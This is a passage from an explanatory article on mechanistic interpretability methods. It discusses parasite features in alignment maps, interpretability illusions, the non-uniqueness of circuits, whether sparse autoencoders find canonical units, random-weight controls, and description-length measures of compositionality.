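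Parasite features are harder to find with rotations because a rotation cannot amplify anything. It measures the difference and moves the state along the same direction, so that direction has to be a compromise between the discriminative and steering directions. In the example, swapping along a direction halfway between gender and number would take the man's state from (−1, −2) to (0, −1), which is still singular. If singular subjects lay at −0.4 instead of −2, the same swap would end at (0, 0.6), which is plural.

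A second theorem gives the conditions for parasite features to exist under rotations. The classes must lie far enough apart for δ_disc to exceed max + δ_steer, and the states within each class must not vary too much along either direction. (The published proof uses the difference of the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way, but their sum works.) These conditions are stricter, but they depend on where the network's states lie, so a researcher can't exclude parasite features just by choosing rotations.

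### Carrying the one

To test the carry variable, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more complex than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates. They intervened on one of those two coordinates.

A successful swap changes the tens digit. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. The map was trained on 34,400 pairs of sums that Llama had solved correctly and tested on 1,000 other pairs. At layer 20, the swaps had the predicted effect at least 96.6 per cent of the time.

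They then removed the two dimensions by setting the state's component in that plane to zero, and let the model continue. Its accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The drop is far smaller than one would expect if the model depended on this plane for the carry. If the last digits are evenly distributed, 45 of every 100 sums involve a carry, so a model that always assumed there was none would get about 55 per cent right.

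A removal test can miss a part that the model uses. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for removed components, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the part. The model may also store a second copy of the carry elsewhere.

Their other evidence is geometric. They moved randomly chosen sums to points all over the plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two clusters separated along one diagonal, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only at points further out along the other diagonal. Replacing one coordinate moves a state along both diagonals, which is how a swap can change the answer. When they aligned the same kind of map with real subject-verb agreement in number, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that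 produce singular and plural verbs.

Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign of a parasite feature. But the angle depends partly on how the map stretches its coordinates, so the position of the clusters seems better evidence. If moving a sum from one cluster to the other leaves the answer unchanged, the network cannot be using the difference between the clusters to add the ten.

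They also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. The high accuracy is therefore no evidence for the proposed algorithm, because absurd algorithms, such as one in which carrying a one adds 3 to a sum, score about as well. This does not show that the alignment with 10 is spurious, since a map could also get these results by misusing a real carry variable.

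### Are these illusions?

Makelov and colleagues had described a related problem that arises even with a single direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron's activation varies with x but doesn't affect the output. Changing the second activation would change the output, but it is 0 for every input, so only the third neuron passes x to the output.

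Suppose we run the network on input 1 and swap in the value from input 5 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds even though the third neuron, which normally determines the output, stays at 1. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. One of the model's blocks of ordinary neurons has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions, called the nullspace, don't affect its output. Swapping activations along a trained direction in this block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the direction's nullspace component, which has no effect by itself, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Swapping the whole block's activations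 slightly strengthened the preference. In the corresponding test for the residual-stream direction, the reduction fell much less, from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that nothing prevents the states a network produces from having a component in the nullspace, so a good direction will usually have one too. They apply the removal test to the third neuron in the copying network, which is obviously the right one. Without its nullspace component, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8.

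This calculation uses the shortened direction that remains after the removal. Wu and colleagues say that restoring it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues do, makes the loss larger. In this network, restoring it removes the loss, and the output is 5. But the illusory direction then also gives 5, because the network has only one output and both directions leave the same remainder, so the test doesn't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one here. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

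Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift in preference still matters because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three such shifts would change it. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only implement the rule "return the other answer" and probably won't work for other facts.

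The carry experiment avoids these objections, since its swaps nearly always worked on new sums and the argument does not rely on the nullspace. Sutter and colleagues consider the earlier illusions a special case of parasite features. They consider a parasite feature spurious because its two directions are causally independent in the network. They define independence only informally, suggesting that two directions are independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if moving along one does not affect where the other changes the output. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but arithmetic connects a carry with adding ten, so the case against the carry alignment depends on the geometry and the removal test.

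### States the network never produces

A swap can also mislead by putting the network in a state that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is common. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce states outside any shape the ordinary states fill, unless that shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In language models, the paper found that three common intervention methods all moved the activations away from their usual distribution.

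Unnatural states are harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. They are more serious if they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with two classes of input, A and B, in which one neuron is inactive for both. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B state changes the network's answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two B inputs, the answer changes only because the intervention activates that neuron. The experiment seems to confirm an account of how the network recognises A, even though no ordinary A input uses the neuron.

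Researchers have proposed training the alignment map to keep the altered states close to ordinary states with the same variable values. In an artificial task with ten classes, this training reduced a measure of the distance between altered and ordinary states from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. It also helped the map work on classes outside its training data. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

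This check can also miss parasite features. In the numerical example, the swap turned the man's state (−1, −2) into (1, 2), which is exactly the state for "The women next to the counter". That state is ordinary, and the model correctly continues with "are", but it would be wrong to conclude that gender caused the change. Sutter and colleagues note more generally that an altered state may be one the model reaches naturally from other inputs.

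### What a limit on the map achieves

Restricting the map makes some false claims harder to support, as it did in the six-object task. Rotations also failed to align Llama with the carry, while the richer map produced a spurious alignment. In Qwen2-1.5B, another language model, the best rotation raised the odds of the verb that gender supposedly controlled by a factor of about 8, and the richer map by a factor of about 17.

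In GPT-2 Medium, however, both kinds of map raised the odds about twelvefold. Sutter and colleagues suggest that even the rotations may be finding parasite features there. Trust in a rotation also depends on the assumption that the network encodes the variable linearly. If a rotation fails, the network may lack the variable or may encode it in another form.

To show that a network uses a variable, researchers need evidence that the same internal difference both tracks the input and affects the output when the network runs normally. A swap along a learned direction does not establish this, because the map may take the difference from one place and apply it in another. Researchers can test for this connection by checking where ordinary states lie, removing the proposed part, and trying to align the same part with outputs it should not control. For the carry in Llama, these checks count strongly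 against the variable that the richer map found, but they do not rule out another carry variable. Sutter and colleagues accept that the model may still represent one non-linearly.

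## Are the features and circuits found in practice unique, and do they beat random controls?

Swapping the values of Llama's supposed carry variable nearly always had the predicted effect, yet the model probably doesn't use that variable. A high score on such a test needs to be compared with the scores of other decompositions of the same network, since it can't single out one decomposition if thousands of others share it. It also needs to be compared with the method's score on a network with random weights. If the method finds equally good features there, its score is no evidence of what training produced.

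### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example, which has two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran its subnetworks one at a time, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit both the neuron's activations and the gates assigned to the neurons before it. They found 45,543 ways to assign gates to all the neurons in a circuit, an average of about 536 per circuit.

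A made-up network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have two readings. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let the inputs be a and b:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)
h2 = ReLU(2a + 2b − 1)
output = 3 × h1 − 2 × h2

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We can read h1 as OR by counting its values 1 and 2 as true, and h2 as AND by counting only 3 as true. The output is then "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But we can also read h1 as AND by counting only 2 as true, and h2 as OR by counting 1 and 3 as true. The same rule still gives the right answer on every input.

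An interchange intervention can decide between these readings. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 0, but give h1 the value it has when both inputs are 1. Then h1 is 2, h2 is 0 and the output is 6, which counts as true because it is above 0.5. If h1 is OR, the algorithm has OR true and AND false, and correctly predicts "true", whereas if h1 is AND, it has AND true and OR false, and wrongly predicts "false". The reading with h1 as OR also gets every other swap right, so the ambiguity came from looking only at ordinary inputs.

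Much of the ambiguity remained when the trained network was tested with interventions. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for sets of neurons that could carry their variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These matches used sets of neurons directly, without transforming their activations, so the ambiguity does not depend on the elaborate alignment maps of Theorem 1.

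They repeated the experiment with other logic gates, random starting weights and layer sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

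It isn't clear whether a large model would have many explanations or few. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations than networks that learned one, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model learns many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but it is also very large, which might increase it. The biggest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, joined to the unaltered earlier layers, gives a circuit for the whole network.

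### Sparse autoencoders and canonical units

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers often use a method that learns the parts from data. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a few parts at a time. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer represents many more features than it has neurons, each as a direction, with only a few active on any input. For a list of activations x, the SAE computes

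z = f(Wx + b)
x̂ = z1 × d1 + z2 × d2 + … + zm × dm + c

Each entry of z is called a latent and has a corresponding direction d. The function f sets most latents to zero. Training reduces the gap between x and its reconstruction x̂, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents small. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, has 73,728 latents for a layer of 2,304 activations. Researchers look at the texts on which a latent is most active to find out what it stands for.

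Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, they moved latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Adding some latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding others made the reconstructions worse, because the smaller SAE already had latents for the same information, which was then counted twice. These latents had to replace existing ones instead. Latents that added missing information appeared at every increase in size from 768 latents to 12,288. The smaller SAEs were therefore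 incomplete, but this doesn't show that every possible SAE is.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein decomposed into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. This is evidence against the latent being atomic, but it doesn't show that the network itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

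Their illustration with coloured shapes shows why a larger SAE may learn compound units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and reconstruct a blue square by adding the directions for "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination. It can then reconstruct a blue square with one active latent instead of two, which the pressure for sparsity favours.

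The nine-latent version is also much less informative. Nine directions can reconstruct any nine activation patterns, just as a table of 81 cells can record any 81 answers. Six directions can do so only if the patterns are additive, meaning that going from a blue circle to a blue square changes the activations exactly as going from a red circle to a red square does. An SAE's training objective does not favor the six-latent version for meeting this stricter condition.

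Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that retraining an SAE on the same data doesn't reliably give the same latents either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's training loss levels off early, while its directions are still close to their random starting values. This may explain the result, because two SAEs with different starting values could both reconstruct the activations well without arriving at the same directions.

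### Features of random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token in the model, and others randomised these too. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different input each time it occurred.

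They measured interpretability with a largely automated procedure. One language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. A language model then reads texts with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

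In the largest model, the interpretability curves for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers tested, while the noise control stayed near chance. SAE reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random models, and quite different for the noise control. The gap in interpretability was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, but a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be.

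Random weights can preserve this sparsity. If activations x are a sum of a few feature directions, then x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are nonzero, so an SAE may still find them. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small simulations SAEs could also reconstruct the activations of random non-linear layers from few latents.

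However, latents in the random models tended to respond to one word, such as "trainers" or "papers", while some in the trained model responded to a theme, such as economic development. The trained model's latents also became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens, which is zero if only one token activates the latent and rises as the activity spreads out. Only the trained models had latents whose activity was spread over many tokens and that still fitted their descriptions well.

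So a random network does contain something for an SAE to find. A latent for "papers" correctly indicates that the word "papers" is in the text, but the word was there before the network processed it. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture more than this in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of it.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead. Using activations from trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first had fixed random directions d. The second had a fixed random matrix W, so which inputs activated each latent was largely random. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each direction could change during training but had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.

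The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. In one comparison, they explained 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 85 per cent for ordinary SAEs. In another, the judge predicted a latent's activity from its description with 88 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent. The soft-frozen SAEs also matched ordinary ones at causal editing, in which researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

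These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the random control does, since a direction that can move 37 degrees can learn a good deal. With completely frozen directions, the explained variance fell to 58 per cent, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. Those two measures therefore reflect some of what training adds. Sparse probing, which predicts a concept such as sentiment or profession from the single most relevant latent, reflects little of it. In one setting, ordinary SAEs and SAEs with frozen directions both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to track the concept by chance.

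This experiment tests whether the usual scores show that an SAE has found meaningful features. It leaves open whether the language models contain such features, because the models had learned a lot. Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores more directly with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In the easier version, all features were equally common. One type of SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other types between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

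TopK's success shows that the easier problem had a solution. The other SAEs found a different set of directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well, and nobody could have discovered this from the explained variance alone.

### Dead salmon and statistical tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found that some of its brain tissue appeared to respond. They had run so many comparisons that a few came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for neural networks, including the random language models that matched an algorithm in the tests of Theorem 1. It also reports that in a BERT model with random weights, some components of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, as long as the analysis did not correct for the number of correlations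 it checked.

A standard correction would remove that result, but it would not help with a classifier that predicts sentiment from the random activations well above chance, because those activations do carry information about the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing such results with what the same method finds in randomised networks. Suppose we run the method on the trained network and on 20 copies with random weights, and the trained network scores highest. If training made no difference, the probability of this would be 1/21, so the p-value is just under 0.05. Applied to classifiers of this kind, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects look much smaller.

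Researchers can use different controls to answer narrower questions. Randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether a result was already in the embeddings. Comparing with a checkpoint from partway through training tests whether later training contributed anything. Some controls, such as randomly rotating the activations, take little enough compute to use on large models.

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how closely the model's output stays the same when they remove everything outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues added formal hypothesis tests to such measures in 2024, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls their work the closest existing example of what it recommends. Interchange intervention accuracy also needs such tests, since researchers usually report it as a single figure with no margin of error.

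Passing a random control doesn't make an explanation unique, because the control compares one method's scores on different networks, while uniqueness depends on how rival explanations score on the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices: the questions an explanation has to answer, the explanations considered, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. In the two-neuron XOR network, two explanations tie no matter how many questions are asked about ordinary inputs, but adding questions about swaps breaks the tie.

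### Decompositions that can fail

The triviality objection is weaker against a kind of decomposition that some networks lack. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick tested networks for what they called structural compositionality, which means breaking a task into subroutines and carrying these out in separate subnetworks. They found a subnetwork for one subroutine by pruning (removing) weights, then removed that subnetwork from the model and checked whether the model could still perform the other subroutine. Often it could, which would be surprising if the model had only matched inputs to memorised templates.

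Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, set explicit conditions for a different sort of decomposition. They take a network that sorts inputs into classes and make one smaller network for each class by switching off some of the original's neurons. Each small network scores how well the input fits its class, and the highest score wins. They state the conditions with four numbers:

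- κ picks out the inputs that the original network finds hardest to decide. In the experiments these are the fifth of inputs with the smallest lead for the winning class.
- ε limits how often the original and the decomposed network may disagree on those inputs, here 10 per cent.
- γ limits how much any two components may overlap, here 50 per cent of the units that either one uses.
- η is the share of the original that each component must do without, here at least 30 per cent.

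The limit on overlap rules out making a copy of the whole network for each class, which would get every answer right. An existing pruning method, Wanda, came close to doing this in one test. Its components disagreed with the original network on only 1 per cent of the difficult inputs, but any two of them could share up to 99 per cent of their units.

Lee and colleagues' method met all the conditions for a small BERT model that sorted texts into 14 classes. The disagreement was 5.2 per cent, or 6.4 per cent after allowing for sampling error, and the largest overlap was 36 per cent. The method failed on the same kind of model trained to sort news into four classes, with 21 per cent disagreement. It also failed on two image classifiers, where any change that made the components more distinct also made them less accurate.

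Lee and colleagues conclude that language models tend to decompose and vision models do not, but one success in two language tasks is limited evidence for this. Their methods may also have missed decompositions that a better search would find. The successful decomposition is also uneven, since for one of the 14 classes the component disagreed with the original on about half of the difficult inputs, although the other components made up for it when the scores were compared. Still, the conditions make compositionality a substantive claim. Every network has some decomposition, but not every attempt yields one with small, distinct parts that give the right answers in the hard cases.

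The conditions don't cover how a component works. Each component is a piece of the network that recognises one class, whereas B1 and B2 are intermediate steps in computing an answer.

### When two interpretations are the same

Counting explanations requires a way to tell when two of them differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They apply this definition by comparing networks without first working out either network's algorithm.

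To compare two networks, N1 and N2, we make variants of each by changing components that don't contribute to the behaviour, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. We then check whether N1's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of N2, counting two representations as similar if a linear map can turn one into the other. If both networks use the same algorithm, N1's variant should be closer about half the time. If it is nearly always closer, the algorithms probably differ. We repeat this for N2 and combine the results into a score from 0 to 1, called congruity, which is highest when each network's variant is closer half the time.

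Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks from each. Congruity was high between networks that shared a solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so it also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

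They then used it on the task of completing sentences that mention two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium use the same circuit for this, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2. This is some evidence that a decomposition can recur in separately trained networks, even if SAE latents often don't.

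The definition depends heavily on what counts as implementing an algorithm. If any alignment map is acceptable, then by Theorem 1 nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, so all the algorithms count as equivalent. In practice, Sun and Toneva avoid this by comparing representations with only linear maps, which assumes that linear structure is what matters. They also need to know which components contribute to the behaviour before making variants. If a network has many circuits that work equally well, the choice among them could affect the score.

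### Several true descriptions

One response to all these counts is that a coarse description and a fine one can both be true, as Williams and colleagues pointed out in discussing levels. Méloux and colleagues grant this. They call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

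This defence works well for many results about SAEs. In one study, a smaller SAE had a single latent for base64 text (data encoded as characters), while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. The three latents subdivide the original category, so both SAEs can be correct. Leask and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. The defence also allows a network to be explained both by its layers and by its circuits, as long as we can say how the layers make up the circuits.

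Saying that a network has many true descriptions doesn't help when two accounts make different predictions about the same intervention. In the XOR network, copying h1's value from one run into another has the effect of changing either OR or AND, and running the network shows which. Pointing to many true descriptions also doesn't help against a random control. If a description fits an untrained network just as well, being true doesn't make it an account of what the trained network learned.

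Choosing between rival explanations is difficult when they all pass every test anyone has run. Preferring the simpler one doesn't always help, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity failed to identify a single best explanation. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same observations, and physicists use both. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use more than one explanation, but that isn't enough for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one.

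Such a set can still be informative if its members have something in common. Before any swaps, both readings of the XOR network described it as computing OR and AND and combining them, and they differed only in which neuron computes which. That is enough for someone who wants to know the algorithm, but someone about to edit h1 also needs to know which function h1 computes.

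## Can description length separate informative decompositions from arbitrary ones?

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to a single best explanation. Sparsity also doesn't measure how much each part contains, so a circuit with two parts counts as simple even if one of them is an enormous table. Description length, the number of bits needed to state a decomposition in a given language, includes the contents of each part. If description length is the criterion, a decomposition is informative to the extent that it shortens the description of what the network does.

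### Hierarchical equality in bits

Suppose each of the four positions in hierarchical equality can hold any of ten objects. There are then 10,000 possible inputs, each with a one-bit answer, so a table of all the answers takes 10,000 bits.

The three-comparison circuit needs far fewer bits. A table for "same" has one entry for each of the 100 ordered pairs of objects, and B1 and B2 can share it. The last comparison takes two truth values, so its table has 4 entries. Together the tables take 104 bits. We also have to specify the wiring, meaning which values go into which comparison. Each comparison has two inputs chosen from six values (A1 to A4, B1 and B2), and naming each input takes 3 bits. One more bit specifies which table the comparison uses. At 7 bits per comparison, the wiring takes 21 bits, which brings the total to 125.

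If we number the pairs of objects and look up the answer instead, the table has 100 × 100 entries. This saves nothing, and we also have to describe the numbering. The same is true of any injective code followed by a full table, because no two inputs share a code and the table therefore needs a separate entry for each input.

There are 2^10,000 ways to assign answers to the inputs but only 2^104 ways to fill in the circuit's two tables, so this wiring fits at most one assignment in 2^9,896. No method that works for every assignment of meanings, such as Westerståhl's pairs or Zadrozny's functions, can give them all short descriptions, because there are fewer short descriptions than assignments. If a decomposition makes the description much shorter, the function must have a structure that very few functions have.

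### Zadrozny's remedy

To solve the problem that his own proof had exposed, Zadrozny suggests in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* that a compositional semantics be defined as the simplest semantics that satisfies the compositionality principle. He measures simplicity by the minimum description length principle, under which the best theory minimises the length of the theory plus the length of the data when encoded using the theory.

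Zadrozny's example has ten verbs and a hundred nouns, which form 1,000 two-word sentences. Each sentence describes an action on an object, except that "kick bucket" means to die. Listing every sentence with its meaning takes 18,000 symbols. A compositional semantics made of tables takes about 30,000, so it is longer than the list it is supposed to explain. He then applied an algorithm that groups words into classes, or joins classes into phrases, as long as this shortens the whole description. The result was a grammar of fewer than 300 symbols, in which one rule covers most of the regular sentences and another lists the idiom.

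An even shorter grammar allows "kick bucket" to have its literal meaning as well as the idiomatic one. This grammar describes a slightly different language from the one in the data, so we have to weigh brevity against accuracy.

### Rebuilding a representation from its parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, had measured only the accuracy. His method applies to the representations a model produces for inputs with a known structure, such as blue squares and green triangles. The researcher chooses a rule for combining parts, such as addition, then searches for vectors for "blue", "square" and so on whose combinations come as close as possible to the model's representations. The average remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error. It is zero exactly when the representations are compositional under the chosen rule.

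Andreas tried the measure on vectors for two-word phrases. The error was low for "application form" and "polo shirt" and high for "nest egg" and "lip service", and it correlated at −0.34 with people's ratings of how compositional the phrases were. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) later applied the same idea to language models, by searching for the function that best predicts a phrase's representation from those of its two parts.

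Andreas proves that if every input has its own structural description and the combining rule can be any function, some rule always brings the error to zero. He concludes that researchers must commit to a restricted rule in advance. A low error can also mean that there was little to reconstruct. In one experiment, he trained pairs of agents to communicate about objects, and some speakers with low errors sent the same message whatever they saw. Some representations are also easier to decompose than others whatever the attributes are, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) controls for this by dividing the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes.

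Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, propose a score that penalises both arbitrary rules and empty representations:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

Here Z is a model's activations on a set of inputs, and K(Z) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. W describes the activations for each input with a "sentence", a sequence of symbols from a finite vocabulary. K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z when given W. This program contains a function f from sentences to activations, and corrections for f's errors. The score is high if Z is complex but a short program can produce it from W. A constant representation scores low because K(Z) is small. Researchers can't choose the sentences freely, because W has to come from the shortest program for Z.

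A lookup table scores low because knowing the sentences does not shorten the description of their representations. Suppose a language has ten words and each of the 10,000 possible four-word sentences occurs once. If each word contributes its own 8 bits to the representation, f needs only an 80-bit table and a short instruction to join the entries, so the score is around 1,000. If the sentences have unrelated 32-bit representations, f needs 320,000 bits and the score is 1, the lowest possible.

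The score also depends on the size of the sample. If each sentence occurs a hundred times in random order, writing down Z takes over 13 million bits but the lookup table still takes only 320,000, so the arbitrary representation scores above 40. Scores are therefore comparable only between samples of similar size.

In simulations where they knew the shortest program, Elmoznino and colleagues found that the score fell as each word's contribution depended more on its neighbours and as the grammar gained rules, as one would hope. They also trained agents to communicate, with and without periodic resets that forced each generation to learn the language again. Languages that developed with resets scored higher than those that developed without them, which scored 1 because their messages were arbitrary labels. Five natural languages scored about the same, but this is weak evidence about languages,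 since the sentences in four of them were machine translations of the same English captions.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers estimate it by compressing the data. In the tests on agents and natural languages, Elmoznino and colleagues also had the sentences in advance. They did not estimate C(Z) for a trained network whose parts are unknown, the usual case in interpretability.

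### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply description length to explanations of whole networks. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A network's *syntax* is a diagram of boxes and wires, and its *semantics* consists of the functions that the boxes carry out. An interpretation is a pair of maps. I_S assigns an explanation to each box, and I_C assigns an explanation to each function. The two maps must commute, which means that

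I_S(box) = I_C(the function that the box carries out)

In the equality circuit, for example, I_S might label the box for B1 "same". To check the label, we look up the function that I_C assigns to the box, which is a table of 100 answers. If the table had "true" for the pairs that differ, the label would be wrong.

Gauderis and colleagues require *compositional faithfulness* as well as commuting, because labelling every box "a mathematical function" would satisfy commuting alone. Compositional faithfulness means that one can reconstruct each box's function from its label, to within a chosen tolerance. If every reconstruction is exact, so is the reconstruction of the whole network. A tolerance above zero removes this guarantee, because small errors in early boxes can grow in later ones.

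Among the interpretations that are faithful enough, they prefer the least complex. Nobody can directly measure how complex an explanation is for a person, so they use a sum of two parts instead. The *representation complexity* is the length of the wiring plus the length of each box's function. The *interpretation complexity* is the length of I_C, which relates those functions to human concepts.

A *compressive refinement* redraws the diagram so that the representation complexity falls and the network's behaviour stays the same. Replacing the table of 10,000 answers with three comparisons is one example. Gauderis and colleagues give another, a linear classifier that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each parameter:

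| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts both read a shared intermediate result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Only the animal part reads it | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

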